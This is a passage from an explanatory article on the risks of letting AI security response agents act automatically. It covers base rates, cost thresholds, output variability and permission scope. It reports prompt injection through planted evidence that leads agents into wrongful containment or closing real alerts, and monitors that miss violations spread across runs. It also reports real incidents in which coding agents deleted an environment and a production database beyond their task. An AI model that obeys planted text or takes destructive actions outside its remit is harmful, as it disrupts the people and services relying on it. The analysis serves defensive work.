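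Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of high-confidence cases where a mistake would disrupt little, with ordinary code limiting what the model may do. Caution is also warranted because the simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, about one every two days, and harmless activity stayed the same, the automatic policy would make about one right containment a week and fourteen wrong ones.

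### Why rare attacks make most containments wrong

This reversal comes from the *base rate*, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are real, and an agent contains 95% of the real cases and 2% of the 990 harmless ones. It will make about 9.5 right containments and 19.8 wrong ones, so two-thirds of its containments will be mistakes. To reach the 99% precision that Microsoft requires of its attack disruption detectors, this agent could contain only about one in 10,000 harmless cases.

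In many security teams, the base rate is much lower than 1%. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of real alert logs in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of which came from true attacks. In contrast, 65 of the 114 scored alerts (57%) from Canale's software belonged to real attacks, because the software filtered and combined events heavily and the number of attacks was unrealistically high. The next table applies the same imaginary agent to all three base rates.

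| Share of alerts that are real | Right containments per 1,000 alerts | Wrong containments per 1,000 alerts | Share of containments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 57% | 541.5 | 8.6 | 98% |

A vendor could therefore truthfully report that 98% of an agent's containments are right, while a customer with a noisier queue could find that most are wrong. The filtering in front of the agent matters as much as the agent. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) gave language models raw security logs and measured a precision of 3.8%, or about one right answer in 26. The paper's own system first condenses the logs into a short list of warning signs, and fixed rules handle the clear-cut ones.

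The last row of the table is probably too optimistic. A filter removes the harmless alerts that are easiest to recognize, so the harmless alerts that remain look more like attacks. An agent that wrongly contains 2% of all harmless cases would presumably contain a larger share of these.

### How likely an attack must be before containment pays

Even an agent that is usually wrong may be worth having if its mistakes are cheap. The earlier inequality for acting at once or waiting for a person also shows how likely an attack must be before containment pays. Let *p* again be the probability that the attack is real, *Cw* the cost of wrongful containment, and *Cm* the cost of failing to contain a real attack, and assume that containing a real attack stops it at no cost. Containment is then cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *Cw* < *p* × *Cm*, and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

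*p* > *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Cm*).

Wrongly isolating an office laptop might waste a couple of hours of somebody's work, say $200, while leaving an attacker on it might cost $20,000. These figures are invented but plausible, and they put the threshold at 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. The agent in the 1,000-alert example is right about 32% of the time when it contains something, so it should isolate the laptop. If all 1,000 alerts concerned laptops, its 19.8 wrong containments would cost about $4,000 and its 9.5 correct ones would prevent $190,000 of damage.

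Now suppose the machine is a payment server. Isolating it stops $300,000 of sales, and an attacker left on it would also do $300,000 of damage. The threshold rises to 50%, so the agent should not act alone, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Over 1,000 such alerts, it would cause $5.9 million of disruption to prevent less than $2.9 million of damage.

Whether the agent should isolate the server depends heavily on *Cm*, which is usually the harder cost to estimate. If the attacker could steal card data worth $3 million in fines and compensation, the threshold would fall to 9% and the agent should isolate the server after all. *Cm* also depends on who is available. If an analyst will look at the alert within five minutes, waiting risks only five minutes of damage, so the threshold is higher on a weekday afternoon than at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

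*Cw* includes the work of undoing the mistake. When Prinos and Brush tested Microsoft Defender in a lab, their software could release an isolated machine automatically, but someone had to release a contained user by hand in Defender's web portal. This manual step matters little for one user but much more when an agent contains twenty a day.

OpenSec's scoring also implies a threshold. A wrong containment loses half a point and a correct one earns a full point. Ignoring a small deduction for each step, containment therefore raises the expected score whenever *p*, the probability that it is correct, exceeds 0.5 / 1.5, or one-third. Once the penalty reaches its cap, the threshold for further actions of the same type falls to almost zero. The scoring treats laptops and payment servers alike, so a model trained on it would have little reason to be more careful with the servers.

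To use the formula, a security team also needs *p* for the case in front of it, and 32% is only an average over everything the agent contained. The model's stated confidence can be a poor estimate of *p*. Canale measured two Gemini models' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, scored 0.25, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Comparing the smaller model's confidence with a 50% threshold would therefore be close to useless. It would be safer to estimate *p* from how often past containments of the same kind proved right, although an organization with few attacks will take a long time to collect enough cases.

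Old alerts can also distort the estimate. Prinos and Brush repeatedly ran simulated attacks on the same machines. Unless they cleared the alerts between tests, the alerts accumulated and raised the machines' risk ratings, until Defender began isolating machines and containing accounts early in the next test. Those alerts came from simulated attacks, but on a real network, many false alarms might make a machine look dangerous in the same way.

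### When an attacker wants the containment

An attacker might also cause a wrongful containment on purpose, which the arithmetic so far has left out. A response agent has to read material that attackers can write, including phishing emails, file names and parts of the logs. If planted text persuades the agent to isolate a payment server, the attacker has stopped the payments without breaking into the server.

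OpenSec includes planted text in every scenario. Barnes counts a violation when a model uses a tool on something, such as a machine or domain, that appeared only in the planted text. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions rarely worked. Text that looked like ordinary security material worked much more often, with the highest rate, 45% of episodes, for Opus 4.6. These figures may overstate the number of containments, because even a search counts as a violation. Barnes considers resistance to planted text a separate skill from restraint. In the eight-model results, however, the realistic text worked most often on the two models with the most episodes of wrongful containment, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

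Planted text can also lead an agent to dismiss a real attack. In Canale's tests, the attacker wanted the model to close alerts. Direct instructions again mostly failed, but plausible explanations of the suspicious activity often succeeded. An attacker who can write into the evidence may therefore be able to push the agent toward whichever mistake helps the attacker more.

Defenders have seen attackers turn simpler automated defenses against legitimate users. If a fixed rule locks an account after five wrong passwords, anybody can lock out a colleague by entering five wrong ones. But whoever writes the rule can see in advance what an attacker could provoke, and can exempt the accounts that matter most. With a response agent, an attacker can try to provoke any action the agent's permissions allow.

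Deliberate manipulation also undermines the cost threshold. Accidental mistakes affect laptops and servers alike, but an attacker will choose the target with the highest *Cw*. The attacker will also make the planted evidence as convincing as possible, so the agent's estimate of *p* will be most misleading where a mistake would do the most harm. For a payment server, it would make sense to require at least one piece of evidence that the attacker could not have written.

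## Why the same alert can lead to different actions

An agent that wrongly contains 2% of harmless cases might fail on the same 2% every time, or it might fail occasionally on almost any alert. Testing each alert only once can't show which is happening. A security team can find a consistent mistake and write an exception for it, but an occasional mistake may not appear during the test or when an engineer later tries to reproduce it.

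### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that for the Sunday login, the model gives a 70% probability to a token that leads to disabling the account and 30% to one that leads to another log search. Two runs will make the same choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

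Many customers can't use temperature 0 to try to make an agent respond consistently to the same alert. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model reached through a particular service. Eight rejected temperature 0, and four from Google accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

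Even at temperature 0, the server's arithmetic can vary. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the total. If a machine kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still leave 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also attributes small variations, even in models that researchers run themselves, to low-level routines on graphics chips.

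Suzuki isolated the effect of batching by running an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single server and sending it requests from eight senders at once. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 350 outputs matched earlier ones exactly. With only that software turned off, the output varied for 58 of 70 requests, and the model's conclusion varied for 5. The software lengthened the run by 18%, so a company that hosts its own model can probably make its outputs repeatable with a fairly small slowdown. It would still have to keep the same type of chip and the same server settings, because changing either changed the outputs.

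Providers also change their models. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same conclusion in all five runs on each day, but for one or two requests its conclusion changed from the first day to the second, under the same model name. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Security* a tool for authorized attack testing in which one component began refusing work it had done a week earlier. Nobody had changed the code, but the provider had changed its safety classifier. They recommend using a fixed, dated version of the model and regularly rerunning a set of known cases.

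An agent may respond differently to the same alert because the available evidence has changed. Logs arrive late, so a search at 3:12 may return fewer records than the same search at 3:20. Paraphrasing the agent's instructions can also change its response. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a model to judge scientific questions and measured agreement between sets of judgments with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when two sets match completely. Identical reruns at temperature 0 scored 0.91 and 0.95, but paraphrasing the instructions lowered the score to 0.68.

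Finally, an agent's early choices determine what it sees later. An agent investigating the Sunday login could reasonably start with the employee's mailbox or laptop. One run might check the mailbox first, find the forwarding rule and follow it to a second account. Another might check the laptop first, find nothing odd and conclude that the employee is traveling.

### How small differences add up

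Two of Noumi and colleagues' customers reported that repeated scans of unchanged code had produced different numbers of findings. To explain this, the paper gives a simple bound. Let *L* be the number of decisions the model makes in a run, and let *κ* be the highest probability that any one decision comes out the same in two runs that have agreed so far. The probability that the two runs agree on every decision is then at most

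*κ* × *κ* × … × *κ* = *κ^L*.

With *κ* = 0.95 and *L* = 10, this gives about 0.60, so at least 40% of pairs of runs will differ somewhere. A model with a *κ* of 0.95 is already fairly steady. When choosing between two options, it makes its more common choice about 97% of the time.

| Chance that one decision recurs (*κ*) | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
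| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Noumi and colleagues conclude that taking decisions away from the model helps more than lowering the temperature. In the example, handing six of the ten decisions to ordinary code would raise the bound from 0.60 to 0.81. Making the model steadier would achieve the same result only if *κ* rose to about 0.98. For the Sunday login, code could always fetch the login records, inbox rules and laptop history before the model starts, so the model wouldn't have to choose where to look first.

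The bound covers the whole path, but two runs can take different paths to the same action. One agent might search the mailbox first and another the laptop, and both might end by disabling the same account. Measuring how often the final action differs requires repeated runs.

### What repeated runs have found

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between runs of the same task averaged 0.87 for the order of tools but 0.69 for the arguments (the details the agent fills in, such as a date or search phrase). Vague requests lowered the score for arguments to 0.52. When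 two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time.

The temperature in those runs was 1.0, which encourages variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, half of them at temperature 0, and found that results still varied at that setting. One model at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agents pursued different solutions. Temperature 0 also reduced one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

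Totals like these leave out much of the variation, because two runs can solve the same number of problems but not the same ones. At temperature 1.0, one of the agents solved an average of 34.4% of problems per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its success on more than a third of them would vary between attempts.

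Suzuki's main experiment is closer to security triage, since the models had to read evidence and choose a verdict. Each deployment received the same 70 requests five times a day for two days. Each request asked whether documents about a medical device satisfied a requirement. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one verdict, and the worst changed 18 of 70 within a day. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. When Suzuki reduced reasoning in the eight deployments that allowed it, seven changed their verdicts on more requests than before.

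A more reassuring result came from an experiment by Canale, whose simulated company was also used to test automatic containment, in which a repeated triage run at temperature 0 gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. But in a later experiment, Gemini 4 with reasoning kept an alert about a real attack in one run and closed the same alert, unchanged, when Canale scored it again. The model had received no other alert about that attack, so closing it would have hidden the attack completely. The two results are compatible because, even if all 169 alerts were independent, a repeat with no changed verdicts would only rule out a change rate above about 1.8% (at 95% confidence).

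### When the argument names the machine

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't clearly predict whether a task succeeded. By contrast, tasks with a stable order of tools succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Variation in arguments is plausibly benign in office work, where an agent can phrase a search or an email in many acceptable ways.

Yagubyan's score for arguments doesn't carry over to a tool that isolates a machine, because a reworded comment can get the same score as an outage of the payment system. Suppose the tool takes two arguments, a device and a comment for the log. Run A isolates a laptop with the comment "suspected password theft." Run B isolates the same laptop with a different comment. Run C isolates the payment server with A's comment. All three runs used the same tool, so their score for tool order is 1. The score for arguments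 divides the number of details two runs share by the number of distinct details across both. A and B share one of three, for a score of 0.33, and so do A and C.

Yagubyan's test of success was stricter than these scores because it checked important arguments, such as an email's recipient. The finding therefore mostly concerns details that can vary without ruining the task, whereas in containment the most important detail is usually the target.

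Medical orders are a better comparison, because a different drug or dose is a different action. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small models carry out 50 tasks in a simulated records system, five times each with identical inputs. At temperature 0.7, the larger model placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 it recorded a different medical code, value or dose.

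The benchmark's pass-or-fail score didn't capture much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, every run failed, although the orders differed. A pass-or-fail security test would likewise count two wrong containments as the same failure, even if one affected an intern's laptop and the other a hospital's admissions server.

These rates probably don't apply to the best current models. The larger of the two models had only 8 billion parameters, ran at reduced precision and passed 18% of its runs. At a temperature close to 0, it never changed a code, value or dose, but its orders still differed in other ways in 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any. But the method applies to models of any size. Bellibatlu and colleagues compare where each order went and what it contained, and ignore harmless differences such as timestamps. A security team could compare each action, its target and its duration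 in the same way.

### A claim of deterministic incident response

Drammeh (2025) argues in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* that dividing the work among several agents removes the variation. In the test incident, a login service had started failing after an update, which was an operational fault rather than an attack. One setup asked a model for a diagnosis, a plan and a risk assessment in a single request. The other split these into three requests, each passing its answer to the next. Over 116 trials, the divided version scored 0.692 out of 1 for quality every time. The single request averaged 0.403 and varied slightly.

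The scores show that smaller requests produced more specific advice in this scenario. But all the trials used the same incident, the same model (TinyLlama, with about 1 billion parameters) and the same random seed, a number that can make software repeat the same random choices. Repeating one incident 116 times provides very little evidence about other incidents. Drammeh acknowledges the single scenario and plans to test others.

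Different advice can also receive the same score. The score depends on whether the advice includes specific details, such as version numbers, and how many words it shares with the known solution, which was to return the service to version 2.3.0 and check its database connections. Drammeh gives "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo" as an example of good advice. It shares four of the solution's nine words (44%). If the agent named version 2.2.0 instead, its advice would share only three (33%). Both recommendations would earn half marks for correctness and full marks for being specific, so the agent could recommend installing the wrong version without changing the score.

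The divided version's score was constant but mediocre, averaging only 0.417 for correctness. Drammeh expects the zero variance to persist with larger models because it comes from the structure. The bound *κ^L* suggests otherwise, since three requests give the model more decisions to make than one. Simpler requests might make each decision steadier, as Drammeh argues, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the decisions themselves recur.

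### What testing and replay can establish

Suppose a team tests its agent on 300 independent alerts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The team can therefore rule out only error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% error rate, an agent that handles 1,000 alerts a day would make ten mistakes a day on average. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 alerts without an error.

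Running one alert 300 times measures how consistently the agent handles that alert, while running 300 different alerts once each measures its average performance on alerts like those. Neither test covers kinds of attack it didn't include, and both results become less reliable if the model version changes. Running each alert a few times can still miss occasional faults. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, five runs have only a 23% chance of revealing it.

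Faults that appear in only some runs are also harder to diagnose. Anyone with the right files and settings could reproduce the failure caused by McAfee's faulty rule. But if an agent isolates the payment server because of a fault that appears in 2% of runs on that alert, an engineer who reruns the alert ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing the fault. If the engineer then rewrites the agent's instructions and gets ten more clean runs, those runs are very weak evidence that the new instructions fixed anything. Ruling out a 2% fault at 95% confidence would take 149 clean runs.

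Noumi and colleagues distinguish reproducing a similar result from replaying a recorded transcript exactly. A complete recording shows an investigator what the agent read, which tools it used and what they returned. If the model is asked to decide again from the same recorded evidence, it may make a different choice, including the correct one. Even this rerun requires the recording, because the logs may have changed since the original decision. A team therefore needs to save the alert, the tool results, and the model version and settings. It can't save the state of a commercial provider's servers, so it may know exactly what the agent did and still be unable to reproduce it.

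### Using disagreement as a reason to wait

A model that proposes different responses to the same evidence may be guessing, so a system could treat the variation as a warning and decline to act. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) turn this idea into a rule in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*. They call an action hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time left to recover from the incident. Examples include patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist and shutting down an unrelated server.

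Their system asks the model for *N* candidate actions and then asks it to predict the remaining recovery time after each one, *T*₁ to *T_N*. With *T̄* as the average prediction, the consistency of the candidates is

*λ* = exp(−(*β*/*N*) × Σ(*T_i* − *T̄*)²).

The sum measures how far the predictions spread around their average, and *β* sets how much that spread lowers *λ*. *λ* is 1 when the predictions are identical and close to 0 when they are widely scattered. If *λ* is at or below a chosen threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise it takes the action with the shortest predicted recovery time.

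In an invented example with three candidates, *β* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 hours give a *λ* of about 0.94, so the system acts. Predictions of 4, 10 and 16 hours give about 0.09, so it abstains. When it abstains, it tries the best candidate in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or asks an expert, adds the result to the model's instructions and requests new candidates. Hammar and colleagues report that, in tests on four public datasets, recovery times were up to 30% shorter than with leading models used alone.

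The formula has a serious gap for containment because it compares predicted times, not actions. If one candidate isolates the laptop, another isolates the payment server, and the model predicts ten hours for both, *λ* is a perfect 1. The paper allows other measures of consistency, and one that compared targets would detect the difference.

Hammar and colleagues also show how to set the threshold from past mistakes. A team collects cases in which the model would have chosen a hallucinated action and sets the threshold high enough to stop most of them. With 99 such cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest consistency value. At most 5% of future hallucinated choices should then get through, if they resemble the old ones. With fewer than 19 cases, the system must abstain every time to meet a 5% limit. The guarantee weakens if the provider changes the model or an attacker plants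 evidence that makes all the candidates agree.

Disagreement between triage methods is more useful for catching mistakes when the methods make different ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of using language models to triage 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. All five caught 32 of the attacks and all five missed 26, but they never all escalated the same harmless alert. Containing only the alerts that all five escalated would have meant 32 correct containments and no wrong ones. Sending every split decision to a person would have given that person a chance to catch the other 167 attacks.

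The rule would also send many harmless alerts to review, because the five methods split on 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 14%. In a queue of 24,000 alerts a day, the low end of the range that Prinos and Brush cite, that would mean more than 3,000 reviews a day. The rule would also have dismissed the 26 attacks that every method missed. Only two of those 26 had a log line identical to harmless activity apart from its timestamp and process number. The logs of the other 24 differed from anything harmless in the test, but the methods still agreed on the wrong answer.

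## Unplanned actions and wider permissions

Even an agent that responded to the same alert in the same way every time could choose an action that nobody had tested. It could also act on systems that older security tools couldn't reach. A product can have either of these capabilities without the other. Microsoft's attack disruption acts on both machines and accounts, but only through actions its engineers built in. An experimental agent that writes its own commands for one test server can invent actions but can't affect other systems. The two capabilities also need different precautions. An agent with narrower credentials can still carry out a harmful sequence of steps on the systems it can reach. Restricting it to a fixed list of actions doesn't limit how many accounts it can disable.

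### How planners generate actions

Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 show how a language model can devise a response that no playbook contains. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) let an action be any text, from one command to a long procedure. They trained a fairly small model on 68,000 incidents paired with responses. The model proposes several actions, and the system picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery time. To make each prediction, the model simulates further actions until it has completed six goals: containing the attack, assessing its scope, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring service. Their later system chooses actions in the same way but abstains when its predictions are too scattered.

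An ineffective action makes no progress toward these goals. The simulation should filter such actions out, but the same model writes the candidates and predicts their results, so it can repeat a mistake from the first step in the second. In tests on logs from 25 attacks and five false alarms, Hammar and colleagues report that 8.4% of their system's actions were ineffective, compared with 11.1% to 12.3% for three leading models of the time. Without the simulation, their system's rate rose to 15.9%.

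These figures may not be percentages. Throughout the results, the recovery time (a count of steps, with a penalty for unnecessary ones) exceeds the "percentage" by roughly five, which suggests that the column counts wasted steps. If so, wasted steps made up more than half of the system's average recovery time of 13.46. Either way, the figures don't measure damage, because an action that wastes a minute and one that stops the payroll system can both count as ineffective.

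*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a later planner with a similar limitation. The model also predicts the next alerts and revises its theory of the attack if the real alerts differ, but its instructions state that a completed goal can never become incomplete again. So if one step of a plan restores a service and a later step takes it down, the simulation still counts the service as restored.

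*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) leaves less to the language model. A conventional planning algorithm decides which server to repair first, and the model only writes the commands, which the system tests in a virtual copy of the network before using them. The planning algorithm classes every server as either safe or compromised, so a healthy server that a command had knocked offline would still count as safe. The virtual copy could reveal the problem if it includes whatever depends on that server. Including all these dependencies is realistic for the paper's five-server test network but much harder for a large company.

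Checking the result on the real system would also help. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), an agent writes commands to verify each recovery action along with the commands that carry it out. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to do so. The experimenters had assumed that their automated defender's actions would always succeed, but some failed and some had unintended side effects. (The defender wasn't necessarily a language model.)

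Plans can also fail because they leave something out. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models disk snapshots from ten compromised cloud machines and asked for a report and a repair plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on any machine. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and stop there. They were also worse at finding the attacker's ways of getting back in (58.8% on average) than at finding the intrusion itself (75.4%). An agent might therefore kill a cryptocurrency-mining program but leave the scheduled task that restarts it, so the attacker could remain even if every step in the plan were correct.

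### How permitted steps can add up to harm

One of Hammar and colleagues' test cases is a server infected with ransomware. The reference plan disconnects the server, looks for other infected machines, copies the disk as evidence, wipes it, upgrades the operating system and restores the data from a backup. If an agent wipes the disk before copying it, it destroys the evidence. Both steps are still on the list of permitted actions, so a check that looks at one step at a time will not catch the error.

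*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for cases in which every action passes its own check but together the actions break a rule that applies to the whole. Suppose a payment system runs on two servers, either of which can handle all the traffic, and the policy lets an agent isolate any single server. The agent isolates one server in response to a morning alert and the other in response to an afternoon alert, and payments stop. Checking which servers were already offline would have prevented the outage. The paper also proves that some violations are harder to catch because they exist only in the relationship between two runs that each obey the rules. A monitor that examines one run at a time, and never flags a run that obeys the rules, will detect none of these violations.

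An agent can gain unintended permissions without an attacker's involvement. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes how a chain of separately authorized tools can end up with more power than any one tool's policy was meant to grant. For example, an agent may have one tool for reading files on suspicious machines and another for running commands on a test machine. If it reads a file that contains a production password, it may be able to log in to production from the test machine.

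A sequence of actions can also stay within every technical limit and still go beyond the agent's job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to sign a new contract.

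Fixed playbooks can interfere with each other too, but there are few enough of them to test together. An agent with only 12 possible actions can carry out 95,040 different five-step sequences without repeating an action, not counting the choice of machine or account for each step. If it can write its own commands, nobody can count the sequences.

New actions are also harder to reverse. When Defender isolates a laptop, Microsoft has already built and tested a way to release it. But if an agent writes a command that removes a suspicious user from every group with access to the payment database, undoing it requires a list of the groups the user was removed from, which the command may not have saved. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design in which the agent must supply a reversal script with every action it proposes. This is sensible, but a new action's reversal script is also new, and a model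 that misunderstood what the action would change will probably repeat the mistake in the script. The script may also depend on a backup that doesn't exist. When Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective steps such as backups fail in *The Detour Is the Danger*, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs.

### Wider permissions and the disabled service account

McAfee's faulty 2010 rule could disable a PC, but it couldn't lock the owner's account or change the company's firewall. A response agent investigating the Sunday login has to read records from the identity service, the mail system and the laptop. If its operator also lets it act on all three, one mistaken conclusion can cause damage in all three.

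OpenAI's guide offers three measures for judging how much damage an agent could do:

- The *reachable surface* is everything the agent can access, including data, systems, actions and outside destinations.
- The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible after security controls have done their work.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

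Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* describes a hypothetical mistake that shows why all three matter. An alert reports suspicious activity on an administrator's account. The agent disables the account, ends its open sessions and quarantines two machines. The account turns out to be a service account, which a program uses to log in to other systems, and a service that brings in revenue depends on it.

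Suppose the program passes card payments from an online shop to a bank and runs on the two quarantined machines. The agent's credentials let it disable any of the company's 2,000 accounts and isolate any of its 3,000 machines, so all of these belong to the agent's reachable surface.

The company has one safeguard: its identity service won't let the agent disable any account labeled as a service account. This should protect the payment system's account, but whoever created it labeled it as an administrator. The agent can therefore still disable the account and stop payments, even if payments are on the company's list of protected systems.

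The maximum completed effect is an outage of the payment system, because the agent can finish all three actions before anyone else makes a decision. The company might respond by requiring approval before the agent disables an administrator. This would stop the most alarming of the three actions, but the maximum completed effect would be the same because the agent could still stop payments by quarantining the two machines. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Here, that would mean a check on any action that could interrupt payments, whether it affects an account, a session or a machine.

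Taking these actions together is also worse than taking any one of them. If the agent only disabled the account, the program might keep running on its existing login for a while, giving staff time to notice the mistake. Ending the account's sessions removes that time, and quarantining the machines makes it harder for staff to repair the program remotely. One wrong conclusion is enough for the agent to take all three actions. An older identity product might have disabled the account and ended its sessions, and an older endpoint product might have quarantined the machines, but each would have needed its own reason to act.

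Re-enabling the account may not restore the service either. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. According to a timeline by Khanduri and De Arkland of Railway, Google restored access to the account seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent ticket, but every computing instance was still stopped and the disks were inaccessible. InfoQ (2026) reported that Railway blamed an automated action that had wrongly flagged its account along with many others, and that Google had given no public explanation. Neither source attributes the suspension to a language model, but the outage shows that restoring access to an account can be much quicker than repairing the effects of its suspension.

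### Outages caused by operations agents

Software developers have already given agents broad permissions, and two of the resulting incidents have detailed public accounts. Neither involved a security response agent.

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours in one of the company's regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment." The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that here it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected.

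Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the outage. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also says the event was extremely limited and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company calls the AI tools' involvement a coincidence and says Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools, but Amazon says that outage never happened.

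Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's conflict less than their dispute suggests. The misconfigured access allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but it doesn't explain why Kiro selected that action. An ordinary script with the same access would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step into it. Amazon is still right that narrower access would have prevented the outage regardless of which action Kiro selected. Its remedies include mandatory peer review for production access.

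The other incident happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS founder Jer Crane was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). The agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

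The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete databases. Railway, which hosted the database, offered narrower tokens, but Railway's Abdelwahab concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

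Railway gave anyone who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its request through Railway's API, which deleted the database immediately. Railway later recovered all of the data and extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

Kiro and Cursor are developer tools, and neither was responding to a suspected attack. Neither these accounts nor those of Railway's suspension describe an outage caused by a security response agent, so they can't show how often such an agent would cause one. Most of the evidence about response agents' mistakes comes from simulations, such as OpenSec and Canale's.

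The permission mistakes could easily recur in security, though. A response agent that runs with a senior analyst's account, as Kiro ran with its operator's, inherits every permission the analyst has accumulated. The PocketOS failure may be an even bigger concern for response agents, because investigating a break-in often means searching machines where people have left passwords and tokens. An agent with a few predefined tools can read such a token but probably can't use it. If it can also run arbitrary commands, it can reach anything the tokens it finds can open, so the list of permissions its operator approved will understate its access.

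### When a flexible agent does less damage

The same flexibility can also prevent outages. A fixed rule that can only disable an account or leave it alone will sometimes stop a payment system. An agent that found out what the account was for could allow its logins from the payment servers and block them from everywhere else.

Suppose mistakenly disabling the account costs $100,000 in lost sales, and ignoring a real attack costs the same. By the earlier formula, disabling the account is better than doing nothing only if the probability of an attack is above 50%. Now suppose the milder restriction costs $1,000 if there is no attack and prevents 80% of the damage if there is one. The restriction is better than doing nothing when the probability is above about 1%, and better than disabling the account when it is below about 83%. Between those two probabilities, the fixed rule has no good response.

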